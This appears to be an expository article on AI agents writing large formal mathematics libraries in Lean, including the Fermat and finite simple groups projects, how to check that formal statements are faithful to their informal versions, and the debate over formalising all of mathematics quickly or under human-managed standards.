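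Asher found that the formal proof follows the usual strategy, but that some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones because they cover only Frey curves, the special elliptic curves that a solution of Fermat's equation would produce. Other results use different definitions, most importantly of "modular", the property of elliptic curves at the centre of the proof.

The source Asher used gives three equivalent geometric descriptions of a modular curve. One is that a standard curve, called *X*₀(*N*), maps onto it in a non-trivial way. The Lean definition uses numbers instead. For nearly every prime *p*, counting the curve's points modulo *p* gives a number *a*ₚ, and the curve is modular if these numbers are also the coefficients of a suitable modular form, a highly symmetrical function. Proving that a curve which meets this definition also has the map requires another theorem,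 which Asher did not find in the code.

None of the differences was a mathematical error in Lean or in the papers, so they don't cast doubt on Fermat's Last Theorem. They matter to someone who wants to take the result about modular curves from this proof and use the map. Asher's comparison covers selected results in one version of the code, and both passes were made by AI agents, which may have missed some mismatches. In a project of 13 million lines, failing to find a theorem is fairly weak evidence that it isn't there.

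A Lean proof can also be right when the written proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They also gave it a proof to translate into Lean, but that proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong, as trying *x* = 0 shows. The chatbot returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean had verified the theorem but not the argument they submitted.

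Bastounis and colleagues found less elementary differences between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't verify every step of the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No method can therefore resolve every ambiguity, but a careful reader can still check a particular sentence.

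A faithful formal translation can still miss the intended problem if the original wording does. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. Comparing the Lean code with the official problem wouldn't show what the people who set the problem wanted.

### When a machine invents the statement

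All these comparisons start from a theorem already written in ordinary language. LeanConjecturer writes its conjectures directly in Lean, and Minimo assembles them from symbols, so there may be no informal version to compare with. If Lean accepts a proof, the statement is true of the objects as defined, but it may not mean what anyone intended.

Some of the usual warning signs disappear when a formal statement isn't translated from an original. If a famous theorem is false in Lean, or has a one-line proof, the translator knows there is a mistake. The same results don't reveal a mistake in a new statement, which may simply be false or easy to prove. If a program proposed the theorem about maxima without the condition that *K* is not empty, it would find the counterexample and discard the statement, whereas a person would add the condition and keep a good theorem. MathlibLemma may have lost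 useful lemmas this way, since a missing condition was the usual fault in the statements that experts couldn't prove.

The English description of a formal statement is often written afterwards, as a name, a comment or an announcement, and it can overstate the result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files on a website whose code an AI model writes. Six kernels accepted all the files, but AI agents comparing them with the site's pages found 13 statements on the pages that went beyond what the files proved. Those statements were then corrected, and 20 further discrepancies were left for later. In most of those 20, the file proved something about its own definition, while the page presented the result as being about the real thing that the definition stood for.

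A conjecture that uses only Mathlib's definitions is much easier to check, because people have reviewed those definitions. If the program has also invented a definition and named it "density", that definition may not match what mathematicians mean by density.

### Reviewing and testing statements

The most direct remedy is for a person to review the definitions, which doesn't require reading the proof. Qiu and colleagues describe a formal project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 items. A program called Lean Compass selected only 14 of them for a person to check.

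A reader has to compare the English and formal statements in both directions. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating research papers into Lean, has its model find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each clause of the English. The model then looks for anything in the Lean that isn't in the English, such as an extra hypothesis. With the faulty Fermat statement, the model would find nothing corresponding to "positive" in the first check, and the second check would reveal if the theorem covered only one exponent.

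Test cases can expose mistakes that are hard to see by reading. Qiu and colleagues describe a theorem in statistics about a sequence of random steps. An early Lean version assumed that each step was known before it happened and that its average, given everything known, was zero. The average of a known step is its value, so every step had to be zero. The theorem was true but covered only a process that never moves. Trying to apply it to a one-dollar bet on a fair coin would have revealed the problem. But a definition can pass several tests and still be wrong in other cases.

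Proving expected consequences covers more cases at once. A theorem deriving the map from *X*₀(*N*) would show that Lean's version of "modular" has the consequence geometers expect. Another option is to translate a statement twice and try to prove each version from the other in Lean. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, did this for 183 pairs of translations and proved 113 equivalent, leaving the other 70 unresolved. If both versions are theorems, each follows trivially from the other, because a proof can ignore its starting assumption. Zhang and colleagues therefore required each proof to use the other statement. Even then, both translations could misread the original in the same way.

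Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language makes some errors obvious. The last version of the theorem about maxima becomes "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as large", which isn't about a maximum. The translator should not see the original or a revealing theorem name, since a language model that recognises the theorem may write down the textbook version instead of translating the code.

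Language models can also compare a formal statement directly with its informal version. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 statements from 18 Lean projects, of which 110 did not match their informal versions. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, while calling every statement a mismatch would have been right 56% of the time. With a short prompt, it caught 81% of the mismatches. A more detailed prompt raised this to 93%, but the share of its objections that were correct fell from 88% to 72%. These figures are somewhat uncertain because GPT-6 Astra supplied the reference answers, and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain.

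Translation into Lean is improving quickly. An agent based on the older GPT-5.2 wrote statements that compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level theorems, but Zhang and colleagues' two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference was due to real errors. Giving the agent Lean's error messages helped it compile many more statements, but nearly half of that gain came from statements judged unfaithful, so repairing code until it compiles can change what it means. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did far better without those error messages. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of their compiling translations, but a later review found real errors in only four.

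Even a low error rate can leave many bad statements in a large library. If 1% of 100,000 statements were wrong, there would be 1,000 to find. A mistake in a definition affects every theorem that uses it, so people's limited checking time is probably best spent on definitions.

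## Have large AI-written libraries expanded formal mathematics?

Measured in lines of code, formal mathematics grew enormously in 2026. Three AI-written projects alone contain about 72 million lines of Lean, nearly 30 times as many as Mathlib:

| Project | Organisation | Announced | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 4 September 2026 | 13.4 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Axiom | 27 October 2026 | 43.1 million |
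| Stacks Project | Axiom | 4 November 2026 | About 16 million |
| Mathlib, for comparison | Lean community | 2017 onwards | 2.5 million |

All three projects started from published mathematics, but the AI agents had to invent hundreds of thousands of statements to fill in steps the published proofs skip. How much this has expanded formal mathematics depends on whether other people and machines can build on the code.

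### What the projects formalised

In an earlier, smaller project, the company Math, Inc. used AI in February 2026 to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing equal spheres as densely as possible in higher dimensions. A team led by Sidharth Hariharan, a graduate student, was already working on a formal proof, and Avigad and colleagues accuse the company of trying to "hijack" that project. Hariharan apparently did not think the AI had finished the job, judging by the title of Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026). His *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026) describes the remaining task as "canonising a verification", which presumably means turning a proof that Lean accepts into one that a library would keep.

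Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was far larger. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents worked largely on their own for 11 days. They produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write), or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities.

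The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument. The agents proved that the Frey curve from any solution would have to be modular, then used a theorem of Kenneth Ribet to derive a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist. According to Xena, the argument works for prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation by four mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes. The agents also reused human code, adapting 106 files from that formalisation and from Kevin Buzzard's project.

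Over several decades, about a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of journal pages. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count 2.05 million declarations and list 715 papers and books. They did more than confirm what mathematicians already believed, because they also found an issue in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the steps in the proof, and avoided it by taking a different route.

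The Stacks Project is an online reference work on algebraic geometry, about 7,500 pages long, with no single main theorem. Hundreds of mathematicians have written it since 2005. Each definition and result has a permanent four-character tag, and Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* uses these tags to link its code to the text. Axiom presents the formalization as a library for others to use, because a modern proof in algebraic geometry may need a long chain of earlier theorems before its own argument begins.

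These projects mostly formalise known mathematics, but a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that several independently written kernels accepted the proof. The proof adds a major new theorem to mathematics, though most of the code is presumably supporting material.

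### How Prove2Me divides a proof

Early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed. The agents lost track of the project's state and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), duplicated one another's work. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere had built for large formalisation projects.

The platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) stores each statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. To prove one, an agent submits a file containing a theorem called `solution`, with exactly the same statement and no `sorry`. An agent can also submit a disproof.

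A proof can use other statements on the platform, including some that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call this a proof-sketch. In outline, it looks like this:

```
import Theorems.lemma_A       -- already proved
import Theorems.lemma_B       -- still open

theorem solution : MainTheorem := by
  ...                         -- a complete proof that uses both lemmas
```

Once someone proves lemma B, the platform automatically marks the main theorem as proved. An agent working on lemma B doesn't need to download or compile the main theorem. If many agents instead filled in gaps in one shared set of files, each change could force Lean to recheck everything that depended on it.

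Chen and colleagues' main example is a theorem about cubes that Hao Huang published in 2019. A cube in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, and one can choose half of them so that no edge joins any two. Huang proved that in any choice of more than half the corners, some chosen corner has at least √*n* chosen neighbours. For an ordinary cube, √3 is about 1.7, so any five of the eight corners include one with at least two neighbours among the five.

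The proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, with a row and a column for each corner. Entries are 1 or −1 for neighbouring corners and 0 otherwise. It also uses the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions in space. The argument needs three lemmas:

- With a suitable choice of signs, half of the eigenvalues are √*n* and half are −√*n*.
- After someone deletes *k* rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue is at least the (*k* + 1)th largest of the original matrix.
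- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Keeping only the 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 chosen corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. By the second lemma, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest of the original, which is √*n*. The third lemma then gives the theorem.

Different agents can prove the three lemmas at the same time and correct one another. While working on this theorem, one agent proposed a statement that left out a boundary condition, and another agent disproved it. The first agent then added the condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

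Before work starts, people check the main theorem, its definitions and a list of milestone lemmas, but they don't check the lemmas that agents add later. A badly chosen lemma can waste time, but it can't change the meaning of the main theorem. These checks protect readers of the main theorem better than they protect anyone who later wants to use an unchecked lemma.

The platform also works on a small budget. For about $400, six agents using two consumer subscriptions wrote 151,000 lines in 13 days to formalise a textbook on bandit algorithms (methods for choosing between options with uncertain rewards). An earlier project by another group used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines on combinatorics, at an estimated cost of $100,000. Chen and colleagues warn that the costs are not directly comparable and that newer models may account for some of the difference.

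Prove2Me checks each proof separately, so the "proved" mark on Fermat's Last Theorem did not yet mean that the whole argument had been checked. Anthropic's team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform, checked that no lemmas depended on one another circularly, and then built everything as a single project.

### Lemmas with a purpose

These projects generated conjectures on a much larger scale than MathlibLemma or LeanConjecturer. The finished proof in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* contains 29,511 theorems that agents had posted as separate tasks, plus about 533,000 supporting lemmas inside the proof files. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

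About 97% of the theorems that agents proved on the platform ended up in the final proof. That figure excludes statements they abandoned without a proof, but it is much higher than for programs that generate statements without a target. Each lemma in the proof helped establish a result that people already considered important.

*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes another system aimed at the classification of finite simple groups. The system uses the same principle. One agent attempts a proof, and if it reports that the theorem is too hard, another agent adds one or more helper lemmas. The system then works on one of those.

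A lemma that helps with one proof may be useless elsewhere, and agents may propose the same lemma repeatedly. About two weeks after the Fermat run, Claude assessed its own code and found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated, word for word, a statement in another proof file. One basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. This repetition is wasteful, but it can help identify missing folklore. A lemma that agents needed hundreds of times is a strong candidate for a library, if Mathlib doesn't already contain it in another form.

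Prove2Me tries to encourage sharing by asking agents to search for an existing statement before adding a new one, and by crediting contributors when other proofs import a statement they proposed. This credit rule rewards usefulness more directly than most measures of interestingness do, but it will probably also give a lot of credit to very simple facts, as citation counts do in Mathlib.

### How the Fermat code compares with Mathlib

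The Fermat proof has about five times as many lines as Mathlib, but the two differ in more than size:

| | Fermat proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 60,475 | 8,312 |
| Median lines per file | 63 | 186 |
| Files longer than 1,500 lines | More than 900 | 2 |
| Time to compile on 96 cores | 5 hours 52 minutes | Roughly 18 minutes |

The file counts and medians come from Ullrich, who attributes the short files to Prove2Me's practice of giving each theorem its own file and separating statements from proofs. Two files for each of the 29,511 theorems would make 59,022 files, nearly the whole total. The compile time for Mathlib is an estimate based on Buzzard's finding that the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long. On average, each line of the proof therefore takes more than three times as long to compile as a line of Mathlib.

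About 31% of the proof's text consists of automatically generated preambles that keep each file's settings stable. Around 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use, up to 2,000 times the default. Mathlib has only five such settings, each for a single declaration.

The code is also hard to maintain. Upgrading it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. The upgrade succeeded, so maintaining AI-written code on this scale is possible. But a library that needed thousands of repairs at each upgrade would always need a lot of computing time.

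### Is anyone building on the code?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the outside projects that import these libraries, or of the theorems from these libraries that have been added to Mathlib. The evidence so far consists of a few individual cases.

The least encouraging case is sphere packing, where Hariharan's team discarded Math, Inc.'s code. They used AI extensively to write a replacement, so their experience is evidence against building on that code but not against using AI to write formal proofs.

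The Fermat proof's intermediate results are too narrow, and its documentation includes a warning not to cite its versions of several famous theorems as the general ones. Claude judges that the code would fail most of Mathlib's automatic entry checks. Claude suggests that people write general versions of the useful parts for Mathlib, using the existing files as a worked example. Those parts include Hecke algebras, modular curves and deformation rings, which are all used in modern number theory.

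Commenting on the proof, Buzzard told Anthropic that AI formalisations "are now robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later, he and his co-authors wrote that the Fermat code "probably has little ongoing value". Both statements can be true, because agents built many layers of theorems on top of one another within the project, but someone working on another problem may have little use for results about Frey curves. Buzzard is continuing his own project, partly because he promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to create a document in which people can explore the modern proof.

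The clearest example of reuse involves another AI-written library. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups uses definitions from Tau Ceti.

It is too early to judge the Stacks library in the same way, but Axiom has at least planned for reuse. It divides the code into StacksCore, which is for code that a person has compared with the original text and brought up to Mathlib's standards, and StacksFrontier, which contains code from AI agents that nobody has reviewed in this way. Lean checks the proofs in both. Contributors can move code to StacksCore after reviewing it, and Axiom hopes eventually to submit as much as is reasonable to Mathlib.

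The project has four maintainers, who review every change. If each could review 1,000 lines every working day, reading 16 million lines would take them 4,000 working days, or about 16 years. They could go much faster by concentrating on definitions and statements, and volunteers can do much of the initial work. But Mathlib had more than 2,600 open pull requests by mid-2026, so moving the code there would add another wait.

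### AI-written libraries with human plans

Tau Ceti tries to avoid some of this cleanup by setting standards before agents write the code. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative are helping to launch the library. People write and review roadmaps of the mathematics it should contain. AI agents write all the Lean code, and other agents review it.

Tau Ceti's review agents follow written instructions, maintained by people, to look for statements that are empty or don't match the intended mathematics, and for proofs that merely move a difficulty elsewhere. The instructions also cover duplication, generality, names and documentation. To keep changes manageable, the project limits most of them to 3,000 added lines and each new file to 1,250 lines. Automatic checks run across the whole library every day.

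Tau Ceti covers foundational material, roughly what graduate students in a subject would be expected to know, and leaves recent research to other projects. One roadmap covers reductive groups, which Mathlib needs before it can define automorphic representations. Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and tries to stay compatible with its latest version. The project won't submit its code to Mathlib, but anyone preparing a submission may copy and improve the code.

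Its maintainers acknowledge that AI-written definitions are untrustworthy at first. They expect trust to grow as people audit the definitions and prove more theorems with them. That expectation is reasonable, although agents could build many theorems on a slightly wrong definition before anyone noticed the error.

Formal Frontier's agents follow existing texts to write formal libraries, and Alonso counted 41 published libraries in October 2026. This could cover a lot of mathematics quickly, but separate libraries may define the same object in incompatible ways. For example, if one library allows a graph's edge to join a vertex to itself and another forbids this, somebody has to connect the two definitions before using theorems from both.

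Other projects preserve finished work without trying to combine it. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes a maintained archive of completed formalisations by people and AI systems. Most of the formalisations are independent of one another. The archive can keep a proof compiling as Lean changes, but someone else must merge the definitions. The Palomar Registry lists projects but does not maintain their code.

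### The case for formalising everything quickly

Asher (2026) argues in *Formalize everything, now!* that mathematicians are already repeating formalisation work. The new argument in OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is short but depends on class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. A formal version that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while one that proved everything took 1.2 million. Most of the extra lines would have been unnecessary if a common library had contained the theory.

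Asher supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. Lichtman's project would define each concept once, link each formal statement to its informal version, and let everyone reuse the results. It could help people find errors in the literature, as the issue in the classification of finite simple groups shows, and help AI systems check new arguments against everything already known.

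Formalizing all known mathematics would take a large but no longer unrealistic amount of writing. Lichtman estimates that it would need about 10 billion lines of Lean. That is roughly 770 times the size of the Fermat proof. At 11 days each, 770 projects of that size would take 23 years one after another, but less than three months with 100 running at once. Checking the code could be harder. At the Fermat proof's compilation speed, a 96-core machine would take about six months to compile all 10 billion lines once.

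Asher recognises these difficulties and wants better tools for building, searching and maintaining such a library. He also accepts that the Fermat code would be hard to build on. He argues for starting a coordinated project now rather than collecting hundreds of proofs like that one.

According to *Review of «Towards a world mathematical commons»* (Alonso, 2026), Prove2Me co-designer Kunal Marwaha similarly wants a broad coalition of mathematicians to use language models to formalise existing knowledge and organise it into parts that people can understand. The argument for this gets stronger as the models get faster, because people who wait may find that companies have already chosen the structure for them.

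### The case for human-managed standards

Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all mathematics to be formalized, and they expect that most of it could be within three years, perhaps sooner. The Infinity Project, an earlier proposal from the think tank IFP, allowed five years. The disagreement is therefore not mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the work.

Avigad and colleagues mainly argue that a formal proof of an accepted theorem has little value if it only confirms that the theorem is true. Few mathematicians doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the benefit of formalising it has to come from using the formal version to generalise results, connect subjects or improve definitions. The benefit is different when the result is in doubt. They accept that the Lean proof was important for establishing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, because most of the written proof was incomprehensible.

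They propose ten values based on Mathlib's own. These include relying on human-managed libraries, avoiding duplication, reviewing additions publicly, and keeping code compatible with current versions of Lean and Mathlib. They would give more resources to Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier as well as Mathlib, so they are not asking people to write or review every proof by hand. Harvard CMSA's summit similarly recommended that subject experts guide the construction and maintenance of reusable libraries.

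Avigad and colleagues' strongest claim is that a poor formalisation of existing results is worse than none. A poor formalisation still contains a valid proof, so the claim can only be true if the formalisation does damage elsewhere. They fear that it could waste money, discourage people from producing a better version and disrupt the practices that research depends on. The failure of a very expensive project could also make it difficult to raise money for another.

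The evidence that AI formalisation discourages people from doing their own is mixed. Buzzard and Hariharan's team both carried on after an AI system had completed a formal proof. But they had already invested in their projects, and a student choosing a new topic might avoid one that a machine had just finished. Because of this risk, Tau Ceti offers to remove material from its library to make room for student projects. If projects are careful about such conflicts and clearly label unreviewed code, a poor formalisation seems more likely to be useless than harmful.

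### Objections to using AI on this scale

Some friends and fellow formalisers of Avigad and colleagues strongly oppose large-scale formalisation with AI. One argument for that view dates from 1979, when Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and generalising it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this to OpenAI's October release. They argue that human attention is scarce and that a flood of unread proofs makes the valuable ones harder to find.

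A formal library avoids part of this problem. People can use a lemma without reading its proof, as Mathlib's users routinely do, and a program can search millions of lemmas. But people still have to choose definitions and notice which results matter. A library of tens of millions of lines can make those tasks harder, even if every proof is correct.

Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that formalising by hand is a way of understanding mathematics. A published argument may be too specific, obscure its main idea with long calculations, or repeat a pattern without identifying it, and the person formalising it has to work out what to change. An AI-written library may contain the same theorem but provide none of that experience. This is another reason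 to keep formalising by hand even when a machine has already produced a proof, though it doesn't show that AI-written libraries are harmful.

Tau Ceti's maintainers acknowledge that running powerful AI systems is expensive and harms the environment. They currently expect contributors to pay to generate their own code, which could exclude researchers with less money.

### What would settle the dispute?

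Part of the disagreement is about how much work it will take to clean up the code later. Supporters of speed can point out that AI systems are improving quickly and may soon reorganise bad code by themselves. But a system able to do that could probably also write a good version directly from the original papers, as the sphere-packing team did with AI's help. In that case, the early code would have been useful mainly for finding errors and checking results in the meantime. The next attempts to turn parts of StacksFrontier into reviewed code should show whether reviewing a chapter takes much less work than formalising it again. If it does, the case for writing everything first becomes considerably stronger.

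People also disagree about the value of code that nobody reads. Its value to machines is easy to test in principle, by giving one group of AI agents access to an unreviewed library, withholding it from another, and comparing how many new theorems they prove for the same cost. Its value to people depends more on explanation. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that connects a formal proof of the Weil conjectures, a set of theorems about counting solutions to equations, with explanations at several levels of detail, so readers can start with the main idea and go down to individual steps. Such explanations could make code useful to people who never read most of it.

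The two sides agree more about control than about speed. Lichtman's proposed library would be public, open-source and independent of any single company, and Avigad and colleagues want a non-profit platform with mathematicians in charge. The largest existing projects do not fully meet these conditions. All four maintainers of the Stacks library, for example, are on Axiom's list of contributors. Others can propose changes, but these four decide which definitions become standard. Those decisions will be harder to reverse once thousands of later theorems depend on them.
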